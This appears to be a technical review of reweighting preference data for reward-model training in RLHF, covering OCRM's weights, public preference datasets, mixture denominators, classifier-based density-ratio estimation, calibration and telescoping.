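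In each stage of training, the developer fits a reward model to the weighted pairs, then runs reinforcement learning against it for 100,000 samples with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm). The next stage begins with new weights for the same pairs. OCRM penalizes the language model for diverging from its version at the start of the current stage, rather than from its initial version as in standard RLHF. At each new stage, OCRM also resets the optimizer and the value function, a network that predicts rewards during training.

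The weights themselves are far from the exact ratio. If w is the exact ratio of a pair, Ackermann and colleagues used

(w / (α + (1 − α) · w))^η, with α = 0.9 and η = 0.001

The term with α limits the expression inside the outer brackets to 10, and the exponent η then brings the result closer to 1. Without the α term, a pair with a log-ratio of 100 would have a weight of e^(0.001 × 100), or 1.105. With it, the largest possible weight is 10^0.001, or 1.0023, compared with 1 for a pair with w = 1. Weights can move further from 1 for pairs that π has become less likely to write, and a log-ratio of −100 gives a weight of 0.905.

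Shen and colleagues show that any reshaped weight is an exact weight for some other target distribution. Raising the ratio to the power η gives a target proportional to μ^(1−η) · π^η. With η = 0.001, this target is almost exactly μ, the source distribution that an unweighted reward model already fits.

The reported gains are nonetheless large on summarization, though smaller on chat. On summarization with Pythia 1B, a small open model, the win rate rose from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6% with three stages of OCRM, averaged over three random seeds. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. On chat, it rose from 21.3% to 24.5% with Pythia and from 66.1% to 69.5% with Qwen. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the 8-billion-parameter model as judge, the summarization win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

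Ackermann and colleagues varied η and α on the summarization task, using two stages and one run per setting. The middle columns show the weights that each setting would give to log-ratios of 100 and −100:

| η | α | weight at +100 | weight at −100 | win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 1.002 | 0.905 | 74.4% |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 1.105 | 0.905 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.0 | 1.35 | 0.74 | 70.0% |
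| 0.01 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.37 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 1.0 | 20.1 | 0.05 | 72.2% |
| PPO | – | – | – | 64.4% |

Every setting of η beat PPO, but the win rate shows no trend in η. This is despite the weights differing by a factor of up to about 400 at the strongest setting and by at most about 10% at the weakest. The differences between settings may be noise, since the win rate with two stages had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across the three seeds of the main experiment. The table has no row for η = 0, which would retrain the reward model on unweighted pairs and leave everything else the same.

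The ablation comes closest to that row, and it also used a single seed. PPO alone reached 59.6%, and resetting the value function and optimizer raised it to 60.0%. Changing only the reference of the divergence penalty, while keeping the first reward model, raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. With two stages, reweighting, retraining and resetting together added 1.1 points to the score from changing the reference alone. That is well within the variation between experiments, since the same two-stage setting scored 68.6% here and 74.4% in the table above, and PPO's score differed by a similar amount.

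The three-stage result leaves a larger gap of 4.2 points, but the weights may not be the cause of that either. A retrained reward model makes somewhat different mistakes from the first one, so the language model can't keep exploiting the errors it has already found. Retraining would therefore help even if all the weights were 1. Ordinary PPO also improved with a weaker divergence penalty but did not match the full method, which suggests that moving the reference does more than loosen the constraint.

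As a guideline for choosing η, Ackermann and colleagues write that η = 0.001 without the α term approximately uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, because the responses in their chat data have 106 tokens. But the geometric mean over one response needs an exponent of 1/106, or 0.0094, and over a pair it needs 1/212, or 0.0047. An η of 0.001 would give the geometric mean over 1,000 tokens. For a log-ratio of 100, the weight would be 1.60 with the exponent for a pair, compared with 1.105 with η = 0.001. Their comparison of η values used the summarization data, so it doesn't test the guideline on the chat responses.

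Controlling the variance does not require an exponent as small as 0.001 either. Raising the weights to the power η multiplies σ² by η², so the effective share becomes e^(−η²σ²). In the worst row of the first table, where σ² is 8, an η of 0.29 would keep half the data. At a divergence of 10 nats per response, an η of 0.13 would be enough. An η of 0.001 would be necessary only if the log-ratios had a standard deviation of over 800 nats. Choosing η to reach a target share would move the fit noticeably toward π. Flattening the weights also reduces the effect of errors in an estimated ratio.

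The best evidence in the paper for unflattened weights comes from a toy problem in which the model chooses a point in a square instead of writing a response. A reward model with only four hidden units has to learn a bumpy reward function. Ackermann and colleagues used the raw ratios and refitted the reward model every 200,000 samples. After three rounds the model's choices were close to optimal, while PPO with the original reward model stagnated. An action in this problem is just two numbers, so the ratio is a product of far fewer factors than it is for a pair of 100-token responses.

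## Preference data whose source is unknown, human or mixed

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that OCRM requires "knowledge of the density of the SFT policy π¹ for all RM training samples". The SFT policy is their generating model μ, and RM stands for reward model. They leave preference data from other sources, including most public preference data, to future work.

### What public datasets contain

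OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) made public the TL;DR comparisons, in which judges chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. Each record contains the post, both summaries, the judge's choice and a "policy" label for each summary. In OpenAI's example, one label is "sup4_ppo_rm3_kl10", apparently a model trained with PPO, and the other is "ref", the reference summary that a person wrote. The record has no token ids, sampling temperature or log-probabilities. OpenAI released code for running some of its models, so a developer might be able to recompute log-probabilities for some of the model-written summaries, but not for the human-written ones, because no model generated them.

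Arena websites collect votes from visitors, who write a prompt and compare the answers of two anonymous models. The fields that LMArena (2025) lists for its July 2025 release identify an answer's source only by the model's name. The name may not be enough to compute an answer's likelihood, even for a developer with access to the model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), an analysis of arena votes, had to classify thirteen models by judgment, including aliases that pointed to different models over time, unreleased models under code names, and models that searched the web. A model that searched the web conditioned its answer on the text it found, so the developer would need that text too.

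About 30% of the votes come from later rounds of a conversation, where the two responses may not share a context. When a visitor continues after voting, LMArena draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model instead gets the previous answer from its own side, so the two new responses continue different conversations. The developer then has to score each response with its own context, and the derivation of w no longer applies as written, because it relies on one shared prompt.

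Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, pooled 17 models, all of which they name, and had two different models answer each prompt. The records that NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* page shows do not include the name of the model behind each response. These are the main public sets of each kind:

| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the responses | Source given per response |
|---|---|---|---|
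| TL;DR (2020) | 64,832 comparisons | OpenAI's models and Reddit users | policy label |
| Arena 140k (2025) | 135,634 votes | 53 models | model name |
| HUMAINE | 174,000 votes | 33 models | model name |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs | 17 models | none shown |
| HelpSteer3-Edit (2025) | 14,461 edits | models, then human editors | original or edited |
| Compar:IA (2026) | 137,293 decisive votes in French | 116 models with at least 100 votes | model name |
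| Arena Webdev (2026) | 6,858 comparisons | coding agents | none listed |

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes the HUMAINE votes, which mostly concern closed models such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes Compar:IA, the French government's arena. The web development comparisons come from *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026). None of these descriptions mentions log-probabilities.

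### The probability of a human-written text

The probability that a person writes a given text is defined only for a repeatable process, such as picking a writer at random from some population, showing them the prompt and asking them to respond. The probability is then the share of attempts that produce exactly that text. This share is too small to measure by counting. A summary with a log-probability of −58 would appear about once in 1.5 × 10²⁵ attempts, and the TL;DR data contain only one human reference per post.

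The probability of a text also depends on which process one treats as its source. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people writes a summary, and a certain summary has probability 10⁻²⁰ for the first and 10⁻³⁰ for the second. The process as a whole produces it with probability 5 × 10⁻²¹. If the data show that the second person wrote it, the developer could instead use 10⁻³⁰, which makes the weight 5 billion times larger. Both choices give a weighted loss that is correct on average. For a TL;DR reference, the narrowest process is the person who wrote the post summarizing it on that day, and a broader one is any Reddit user who has read the post summarizing it.

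The weighted loss needs only the ratio of a text's probability under π to its probability under the human distribution. A developer can estimate this ratio with a classifier or with a language model fitted to the human texts.

Leaving the denominator out of the likelihood ratio changes the target distribution. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, work with logs from an unknown mixture of language-model configurations. They fit a model to the logs and multiply its probabilities by the new agent's, without dividing by the old source's. They justify this as a way of keeping the estimate close to the logged data. But if the old source μ writes response A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the new agent π writes each half the time, multiplying by π alone leaves the proportions at 90 to 10. They state that the full-strength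 version recovers the new agent's distribution exactly, but by their own formula for importance weights this holds only if the old source gave every action the same probability.

WPO, the DPO variant that weights by π alone, depends on the same condition. Ackermann and colleagues call this a possibly reasonable assumption for a developer who has no access to μ. They write that WPO consistently improved on DPO, but in their own six comparisons WPO had the higher win rate in three, by up to 3.3 points, and the lower one in the other three, by up to 3.1.

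### Text that no source would produce

Weights can only rescale pairs that are in the data. If 10% of π's responses lie outside the support of the data, 19% of π's pairs contain at least one such response, and the weighted loss covers only the other 81%. The average of the exact weights is then 0.81 instead of 1. A developer can't reliably use this average to measure the missing share, because a finite sample that misses a few pairs with huge weights also has an average below 1.

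The data can only give bounds for the missing pairs, as Chen and colleagues explain for sequence data in general. Suppose judges prefer the shorter response in 70% of the pairs that the data cover. The figure for all of π's pairs could then be anywhere from 57% to 76%, depending on what judges would choose in the 19% that the data don't cover. Narrowing this range requires an assumption, for example that preferences change smoothly between similar texts. Using the reward model implicitly adds such an assumption, because the model gives every text a score.

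*Beyond IPS* proposes a test for advertising systems that would also suit preference data. It measures "cold-start mass", the share of a new policy's choices that the logs were very unlikely to contain. A choice counts if a perfect classifier would put the probability that it came from the logged source below a threshold. If the share is large, *Beyond IPS* recommends an online test instead of a decision based on the logs. For a reward model, the equivalent would be to sample responses from π, measure how many are unlikely to have come from the source of the data, and collect new comparisons on those.

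HelpSteer3 is an extreme case because its 17 models generated their responses at temperature 0, always taking the most likely token, according to the companion paper, *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Apart from rounding effects, each model then had one possible response per prompt and wrote it with probability 1. The denominator is therefore 1 for every response, and the weight reduces to the response's probability under π. But the data can contain at most 17 different responses to a prompt. If each has a log-probability of around −200 under π, their total probability under π is about e⁻¹⁹⁷.

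The earlier *HelpSteer* (2023) used temperature 1.0 with top-p 0.80 and top-k 1,000, which allows a great variety of responses and excludes only those containing an unlikely token. These settings are far more useful for reweighting, though both datasets may be equally good for training a reward model without weights.

### Edited, filtered and selected responses

For HelpSteer3-Edit, human editors revised model responses according to written feedback from other people. A developer could turn these into preference pairs by treating the edited version as preferred. The probability of such a pair is μ(y1|x) · E(y2|x, y1), where E stands for the editor. Suppose the original y1 has a log-probability of −60 under both π and μ, the edited text y2 has −63 under π, and the editor's log-probability of making these changes is −10. The log-weight is then (−60 − 63) − (−60 − 10) = −53. The weight is practically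 zero because two independent samples from π would almost never be near-copies of each other.

The developer can avoid this problem by instead estimating the loss on pairs in which π writes the original response and the same editor revises it. The editor's term then cancels from the ratio, like the judge's, leaving π(y1|x) / μ(y1|x). The fitted reward model learns how π's responses compare with corrected versions of them, which is less directly useful in reinforcement learning than how π's responses compare with each other. Selection also limits the data, because Wang and colleagues did not send responses for editing if most annotators had found them perfectly helpful or not helpful.

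The effect of filtering depends on what happens to a pair that fails the filter. The collectors of the web development data dropped pairs in which a website failed to build or the two outputs differed in less than 5% of their characters. Dropping a pair because of its text changes the probability of every remaining pair by the same factor, so the weights stay correct up to a constant. However, the data then contain no pairs of the dropped kinds, so a reward model fitted to them gets no evidence on how judges would rate a website that doesn't build.

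If the collector redraws responses for the same prompt until a pair passes, the correct weight is the usual ratio multiplied by the prompt's pass rate. Leaving out the pass rate gives a prompt with a 10% pass rate nine times too much weight relative to one with a 90% pass rate.

Some filters depend on how the judges voted. The web development data exclude ties and votes cast in under one minute or after more than ten, and HelpSteer3-Preference excludes pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly. The remaining labels can suggest stronger preferences than the judges had, and no ratio of text probabilities corrects this.

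In best-of-n selection, a source draws n responses and keeps the one that a scoring model likes most. If F(y) is the probability that a fresh draw scores lower than y, and ties are negligible, the probability of the kept response is

n · μ(y|x) · F(y)^(n−1)

With n = 16, a response at the top of the range is 16 times as likely in the data as under μ, and a response at the median is about 2,000 times less likely. A developer who divides by μ therefore gives the first 16 times too much weight and the second about 2,000 times too little. The developer can easily estimate F by drawing new responses from μ and scoring them, provided they still have both μ and the scoring model. When the pair consists of the best and the worst of n draws, its probability is n(n−1) · μ(y1|x) μ(y2|x) · (F(y1) − F(y2))^(n−2), which doesn't factor into one term per response.

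### Mixtures of known sources

Suppose the developer can run every source, and source k, with probabilities μk, wrote a share αk of the responses. A valid denominator for a response is either its probability under the source that wrote it, μk(y|x), or its probability under the whole mixture, Σ αk μk(y|x). Statisticians call the second choice multiple importance sampling.

Take a response with a log-probability of −60 under π, −58 under source 1 and −75 under source 2, where the two sources contributed equal shares. Its weight is:

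| Denominator | source 1 wrote it | source 2 wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| the labelled source | 0.135 | 3.3 million |
| the mixture | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The mixture weight is 2e⁻², or about 0.27, because source 2 adds almost nothing to the denominator. Weighting by the labelled source gives the same average. When this text appears, source 2 wrote it only about once in 24 million cases, but the weight is then 3.3 million, so these cases add 3.3 million / 24 million ≈ 0.135 to the average. Source 1 adds the other 0.135. With the labelled source, half of the text's expected contribution depends on an event that almost no dataset contains, and if it does happen, that one response outweighs everything else.

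In general, the mixture weight is the average of the labelled-source weights over the sources that might have written the text, weighted by the probability that each one wrote it. If the source was chosen at random, the mixture weight never has more variance than the labelled one, because averaging cannot increase variance. It also requires only that at least one source cover each response π can produce, whereas the labelled weight requires every source to cover all of them.

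The α term in OCRM's weights also makes the denominator a mixture, with a 10% share for π. Because π generated none of the data, this term changes the quantity being estimated, as Chen and colleagues note of such ratios. The same formula would be exact if π had generated both responses in 10% of the pairs.

The mixture weight doesn't need the source of each response, so it suits pools such as HelpSteer3's, where the sources are known but individual records don't name them. It does need each source's share of the responses, which may depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues say that larger models wrote more of the responses, but don't give exact proportions. If a code model mainly answered code prompts, its αk for those prompts would differ from its share of the whole dataset.

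### Mixtures over pairs

A preference pair needs the probability of two responses together, and the sources of the two are often dependent. Suppose a dataset always pairs a human text with a model text, in random order. Writing h for the human source and m for the model, the probability of a pair is

½ · [h(y1) m(y2) + m(y1) h(y2)]

The product of two separate mixtures, ½[h(y1) + m(y1)] · ½[h(y2) + m(y2)], includes the terms h(y1) h(y2) and m(y1) m(y2). These terms describe pairs with two human texts or two model texts, which the dataset never contains.

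A simplified example shows the effect. Let every response be either terse or polished. The human writes tersely 90% of the time, the model writes polished text 90% of the time, and π writes exactly like the model. The last column gives the weight that the pair formula would assign:

| Pair | share in the data | share under π | weight from the product | share after that weighting | correct weight |
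|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both polished | 9% | 81% | 3.24 | 49% | 9.0 |
| one of each | 82% | 18% | 0.36 | 50% | 0.22 |
| both terse | 9% | 1% | 0.04 | 1% | 0.11 |

Using the product amounts to assuming that 25% of the pairs in the data are polished on both sides, when the true figure is 9%, so these pairs get too little weight. When the reward model is fitted, half of the total weight would still fall on comparisons between polished and terse text, which π rarely produces. The product's weights also vary less, so the estimated effective sample size would be too high.

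With many sources, the denominator is Σ αjk μj(y1|x) μk(y2|x), where αjk is the share of pairs whose first response came from source j and second from source k. In HelpSteer3-Preference, αjj is zero for every model because two different models answered each prompt. If the 17 models had equal shares, the product of mixtures would imply that about 6% of pairs came from a single model. Both responses in a pair from π come from one model, so the error is largest for the pairs that matter in reweighting to π.

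The shares αjk depend on how the collectors chose opponents. In Compar:IA, 72% of the decisive votes came from random pairs, 19% from pairs that the user selected, and 8% from deliberate matches between large and small models. Users may pick models to suit their question, which would make the shares depend on the prompt. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a four-day collection that began on the third day to favor pairs of models with close ratings, and on the last day fixed one model's share of battles at 20%. A developer could count the actual pairings over the four days, or compute separate shares for each period if the prompts also changed. In the same arena, when a model's answer ended inside its reasoning, the software closed the reasoning and let the model write a final answer. The sum should exclude the closing text that the software inserted.

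The computation grows with the number of sources because every source has to score every response. Scoring the responses in Compar:IA's 137,293 decisive French votes with its 116 models would take about 32 million forward passes, if all the models were available.

### When only some sources are known

If the records name the source of each response, a developer can keep only the pairs for which both sources are available. The remaining pairs are a known mixture once the shares are recomputed. This filtering can discard most of the data. For example, if an arena pairs 15 models uniformly at random, a developer who can run four of them keeps 6% of the pairs.

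About 48% of the pairs contain at least one response from the four models. For a pair with one known and one unknown source, the developer can weight the known side alone, by π(y1|x) / μ(y1|x). As with the editor, the unknown source's probability cancels if the target is a comparison between π's response and one from the same unknown source. In the TL;DR data, this would fit the reward model to comparisons between π's summaries and human references without anyone having to define a human probability. However, reinforcement learning needs a reward model that ranks π's summaries well against each other. Munos and colleagues showed that a misspecified reward depends on the opponents, so a model that ranks π's summaries well against those of Reddit users may not do this.

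Without source labels, the known sources still give an upper limit on the weight. The true denominator is at least Σ αk μk over those sources, so the true weight is at most π divided by that sum. In the example with log-probabilities of −60, −58 and −75, a developer who knew only source 1 and its share would get a limit of 0.27, almost exactly the right weight. A developer who knew only source 2 and its share would get a limit of 6.5 million. The limit is tight for text that a known source tends to write, but nearly useless for text typical of the unknown source, where the developer has to estimate the missing term.

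## Estimating the ratio with a classifier

A developer who can't compute μ's probabilities can train a classifier to tell μ's responses from π's and estimate the density ratio π(y|x) / μ(y|x) from the classifier's odds.

### Deriving the weight from Bayes' rule

Suppose the classifier trains on n_π responses from π and n_μ responses from μ, all to the same prompts. The two sources supply any particular response y in proportion to n_π π(y|x) and n_μ μ(y|x), so by Bayes' rule the probability that π wrote it is

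p = n_π π(y|x) / (n_π π(y|x) + n_μ μ(y|x))

Dividing p by 1 − p removes the sum, and what remains is the density ratio times the ratio of class sizes. Hence

π(y|x) / μ(y|x) = [p / (1 − p)] · (n_μ / n_π)

With 10,000 responses from π and 30,000 from μ, a classifier output of p = 0.6 gives odds of 1.5 and a density ratio of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. Most classifiers compute the log-odds, or logit, before p, and adding log(n_μ / n_π) to the logit gives the log-ratio.

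The class-size factor is easy to invert by mistake. *Mitigating Statistical Bias within Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Ghalebikesabi, Wilde and colleagues, 2021) derives it correctly but prints it inverted in the formula for the log-weight. In the example, the inverted factor gives 0.5 instead of 4.5. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) notes that such constants usually don't matter, because they multiply every weight equally. They do matter if a developer caps the weights, because a wrong constant changes which weights exceed the cap.

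The method needs fresh responses from π but no new labels from judges. The responses have to answer the same prompts as the preference data, or the classifier can recognize the source by the prompt. Reinforcement learning produces many responses from π anyway, but most of them come from earlier versions of the model. The procedure is:

1. For each prompt in the preference data, sample two responses from π with the temperature, truncation and length limit that reinforcement learning will use.
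2. Put both sets of responses through the same text processing. A trailing space can be enough to identify the source.
3. Split the prompts into, say, five parts. Score the recorded responses in each part with a classifier that trained only on the other four.
4. Calibrate the logits on held-out text.
5. Convert each logit into a log-ratio, add the log-ratios of the two responses in a pair, and exponentiate.
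6. Check the weights against known averages, then cap or flatten them.

Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, followed much the same procedure for simulated robots. They trained a classifier on balanced batches from a small set of verified recordings and a large set they had partly corrupted. The classifier scored each recording as a whole, and they limited the weights to between 0.001 and 2 before training a controller on the weighted recordings. The controller kept over 80% of its performance with up to 60% of the recordings corrupted. But in most settings it also kept more than half with all of them corrupted, when there were no clean recordings left to favor, so the weights can't fully explain the result.

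Their problem is also easier than reweighting preferences. If half of the recordings are clean, the density ratio of clean recordings to the whole set can't exceed 2, because the clean ones are part of the set. Preference data aren't guaranteed to contain any fixed share of π's responses, so the ratio has no such limit.

### Single responses or pairs

The procedure above classifies each response separately and multiplies the two ratios, which is correct if μ generated the two responses to a prompt independently. The classifier's errors also multiply. If it overestimates the log-ratio of long, polished answers by 0.5 nats each, a pair of such answers gets 2.7 times too much weight.

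If the two responses depend on each other, even a perfect classifier of single responses gives wrong weights, because multiplying its ratios amounts to using the product of two mixtures. In the earlier example with terse and polished texts, it would give a pair of polished responses a weight of 3.24, while a classifier that takes both responses as input would give the correct weight of 9.

A pair classifier therefore suits data with edited responses or deliberately chosen opponents. Many datasets store the preferred response first, while pairs sampled from π have no label and come in random order, so the classifier can identify recorded pairs by the better response coming first. The developer has to shuffle the responses within each pair before training. When the responses in a pair are independent, the KL divergence between pair distributions is twice that between single-response distributions.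 This makes pairs easier to tell apart than single responses, but it also makes the ratio harder to estimate.

### Losses for fitting a ratio

Least squares is one alternative to classification for fitting a ratio model r(y). It minimizes the average of (r − w)² over μ's responses, where w here is the true ratio for a single response, which is unknown. The square expands into r² − 2rw + w². The average of rw over μ's responses equals the average of r over π's, and w² doesn't depend on r. The developer can therefore fit r without knowing w, by minimizing the average of r²/2 over μ's responses minus the average of r over π's.

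Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, treats these losses as members of one family. With unlimited data, each minimizes a Bregman divergence, a measure of error built from a convex function φ. If the true ratio of a response is a and the estimate is b, the error is

φ(a) − φ(b) − φ′(b) · (a − b)

averaged over μ's responses. The second derivative φ″(c) determines how much an error counts when the ratio is near c. In the table, E_π and E_μ are averages over the responses of each source, and the last two columns give the error for an estimate that is half the true ratio.

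| Loss | quantity to minimize | φ″(c) | true ratio 1 | true ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistic | E_π log(1 + 1/r) + E_μ log(1 + r) | 1 / (c(1 + c)) | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| boosting | E_π r^(−1/2) + E_μ r^(1/2) | c^(−3/2) | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| Kullback–Leibler | E_μ r − E_π log r | 1/c | 0.19 | 19 |
| least squares | ½ E_μ r² − E_π r | 1 | 0.13 | 1,250 |
| exponential weight | ¼ E_μ e^(2r)(2r − 1) − ½ E_π e^(2r) | e^(2c) | 0.49 | about 10⁸⁶ |

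With the logistic loss, estimating a ratio of 100 as 50 adds only 2.6 times as much loss as estimating a ratio of 1 as 0.5. But π tends to generate the responses with large ratios, and those responses have the most weight in the weighted fit. None of the four standard losses has a φ″ that increases with c, so Zellinger designed new losses with an increasing φ″, including the one with the exponential weight in the last row.

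In a toy regression with a shifted input distribution, weights from the exponential loss gave a squared error below 0.040 on the target distribution, while weights from the logistic loss gave an error above 0.067. Zellinger then used estimated ratios to choose settings for neural networks applied to a new domain, in 484 tasks with product reviews, motion sensors and images. The exponential loss was among the best methods in 56% of the comparisons, least squares in 23%, boosting in 17% and logistic in 13%. The average gains were small. On the reviews, the exponential loss gave 78.9% accuracy with one selection method, against 78.1% for least squares and 77.4% for logistic. With the other selection method, it tied with logistic on the sensor data and was 0.1 points behind least squares on the images.

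The exponential loss, as it stands, is a poor fit for text. The term e^(2r) overflows 32-bit arithmetic once r passes 44, and well before that a single response can dominate training. With few samples, this loss also gives flatter estimates. Least squares may be a reasonable compromise where the ratios stay moderate.

Training with a preference loss can itself be a way to fit a ratio. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) builds on work that treats DPO as the logistic case of ratio matching, and derives token-level preference losses from the wider ratio-matching family.

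### Relative and unbounded ratios

Developers can also estimate a ratio that can't become large. The relative ratio puts a share λ of π into the denominator:

m = w / (λw + 1 − λ)

The weight m never exceeds 1/λ. The α term in OCRM's weights has this form, with λ = 0.1. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) fits m directly by least squares and uses it as the weight, because the plain ratio can diverge where the old source has little probability.

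They also argue against estimating the weights once and training afterwards, because with neural networks and complex data, errors in the weights pass straight into the trained model. Instead, they alternate between the two steps and let both share the network that extracts features. They trained image and tabular classifiers on groups of examples for which only the proportion of positives was known, with 5,000 examples from the old distribution and 100 to 300 from the new one. Compared with the same method with all weights set to 1, weighting raised accuracy by 2.9 points on one image task and by 0.1 to 0.9 points on the other five, but lowered it by 0.3 points on the tabular task.

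Because a relative ratio changes what the reward model fits, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, use it only as an intermediate step. They estimate m, cap it slightly below its limit, and then recover the ordinary ratio as

w = (1 − λ)m / (1 − λm)

The cap is necessary because this formula is very sensitive to m near the limit. If λ is 0.5, an m of 1.99 gives a ratio of 199 and an m of 1.999 gives 1,999, so an increase of less than half a percent in the estimate increases the weight tenfold. They prove that the resulting regression converges at a near-optimal rate even if the ratio is unbounded, provided that the ratio has a finite moment above the second and the number of unlabeled samples grows fast enough with the number of labeled ones.

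Text ratios may satisfy the moment condition and still be unusable in practice. Under the normal approximation from earlier, the average of w³ is e^(3σ²). For 200-token pairs whose token log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.2, this average is about 26 billion. Also, the proof covers kernel methods (regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs), which reward models don't use.

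### Calibration and overfitting

A classifier can sort responses accurately even if its probabilities are wrong. Suppose it outputs 0.99 for a group of responses, 95% of which π generated. This doesn't reduce its accuracy, but the odds are 99 instead of 19, so every weight in the group is 5.2 times too large. Dockès and colleagues therefore require a calibrated classifier, one whose probabilities match the actual frequencies, and Chen and colleagues' survey applies the same requirement to any score exponentiated into a ratio.

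The error in the estimated ratio grows with the ratio. A small error in p changes the estimate by that error times (1 + ratio)², the same factor that appears in Pandian and Baheri's error bound. An error of 0.01 in p shifts a ratio of 2 by about 0.09 and a ratio of 10 by about 1.2.

The usual way to correct a miscalibrated classifier is to replace each logit z by a·z + b, with a and b fitted on held-out responses. This corrects a classifier that is overconfident on every kind of response. It doesn't help much if the classifier is overconfident on code and underconfident on summaries, because the two errors can cancel in the fit. Held-out data also can't verify extreme outputs. Among 1,000 held-out responses with an output of 0.999, about one should come from μ, and a developer who finds one or none can't tell whether the correct output is 0.999 or 0.9999.

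True ratios also satisfy identities that a developer can check. The average of the ratio over μ's responses is 1, and for any measurable property of a response, the weighted average over μ's responses equals the plain average over π's. If μ's responses average 120 tokens and π's average 80, the weighted average of μ's should be close to 80. As with exact weights, these averages become unreliable when a few rare responses should carry most of the weight. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) builds such identities into training as constraints on the network. On tabular data, the resulting weights gave lower error on the new distribution than no weights or classical ratio estimators.

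Step 3 splits the data because a language model fine-tuned as a classifier can overfit by memorizing its training responses. If the developer computes weights for those responses, the classifier assigns nearly all of them to μ and the weights fall toward zero. The split has to be by prompt, since two responses to one prompt often share phrases.

The least-squares objective can also overfit. On a finite sample it has no lower bound, because a flexible network can keep increasing r on π's training responses while holding it near zero on μ's. The relative version can't fall below −1/λ (leaving out a constant), which is a practical reason to use it.

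### The density chasm

When the sources are too far apart, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate the ratio poorly, and calibration and data splitting don't help. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this problem the density chasm in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In their experiments it appeared when the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats.

The classifier has too few informative examples to estimate extreme ratios. Responses whose true ratio is above 10,000 have a total probability of at most 1 under π, so their total probability under μ is less than 1 in 10,000. A sample of 10,000 responses from μ contains, on average, fewer than one of them. The classifier's training data in that region come only from π and are as compatible with odds of 20,000 as with odds of 20 billion. The same holds in reverse for ratios below 1 in 10,000. Since log 10,000 is 9.2,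 any log-ratio beyond about 9 nats in either direction is an extrapolation at this sample size.

These differences barely change the logistic loss. If the logit of a response from μ goes from −10 to −20, the loss on it falls by 0.000045, while the implied ratio falls by a factor of 22,000. Once the classifier perfectly separates the classes in the training data, scaling up all the logits always lowers the loss, so their size depends on how long training ran and how strongly the developer regularized the classifier.

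The normal approximation shows how soon this happens. If the log-ratio of a response has variance σ², the KL divergence is σ²/2 and the best possible classifier is right with probability Φ(σ/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

| KL divergence per response | best possible accuracy | of 10,000 responses from μ, number that look more like π's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 69% | 3,085 |
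| 2 nats | 84% | 1,587 |
| 5 nats | 94% | 569 |
| 10 nats | 98.7% | 127 |
| 20 nats | 99.9% | 8 |

The last column gives the number of responses in the region of overlap, where a classifier can learn how the odds change. Eight responses fall there at 20 nats.

Comparisons of human text with model text often fall in the lower rows of the table. In 2019 OpenAI reported that its detector identified about 95% of the text from the largest GPT-2 model, which was weak by later standards. If the detector also misclassified only about 5% of human text, the divergence in the table is about 5.4 nats per response, or 10.8 per pair. The true divergence is probably higher, because the detector was probably less accurate than the best possible one. Reinforcement learning can also move π this far from the source, even if both started as the same model.

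Most recorded responses then have log-ratios that the classifier can't estimate. At 20 nats, recorded responses typically have log-ratios around −20, with a standard deviation of 6.3. Two recorded responses with log-ratios of −14 and −26 have true ratios that differ by a factor of 163,000, but the training data contain no response from π that resembles either of them.

This matters because a developer with exact ratios can flatten them. Without flattening, both weights are practically zero, and even exact weights would leave very few effective pairs at such a distance. Raising the ratios to a power of 0.13, as in the earlier example, turns a difference of 12 nats into a factor of 4.8, which is a usable weight. Flattening doesn't work on the estimates of a saturated classifier because their order is unreliable.

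### Telescoping

Reducing the classifier's error with more data can take a very large number of samples. Rhodes and colleagues show this with two normal distributions centered at zero, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of one millionth. The ratio at the center is a million, and the divergence is only 13.3 nats. They gave the classifier the correct functional form and fitted its single parameter by grid search, so only sampling error remained. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the estimate was still far off. There is only about a 2% chance that any of the broad distribution's samples falls within three of the narrow distribution's standard deviations from the center. Each further reduction in the error by a fixed amount required multiplying the sample size.

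Their remedy, telescoping, places intermediate distributions between the two and estimates the ratio of each to its neighbor:

p₀ / p_m = (p₀ / p₁) · (p₁ / p₂) · … · (p_{m−1} / p_m)

Here p₀ is π and p_m is μ. Neighboring distributions overlap, so each classification is hard and its odds are informative. In the toy problem, telescoping with three intermediate distributions gave an almost exact answer from the same 10,000 samples. On larger problems with neural networks, it gave accurate estimates of mutual information (the KL divergence between a joint distribution and the product of its marginals), even at values of more than 30 nats.

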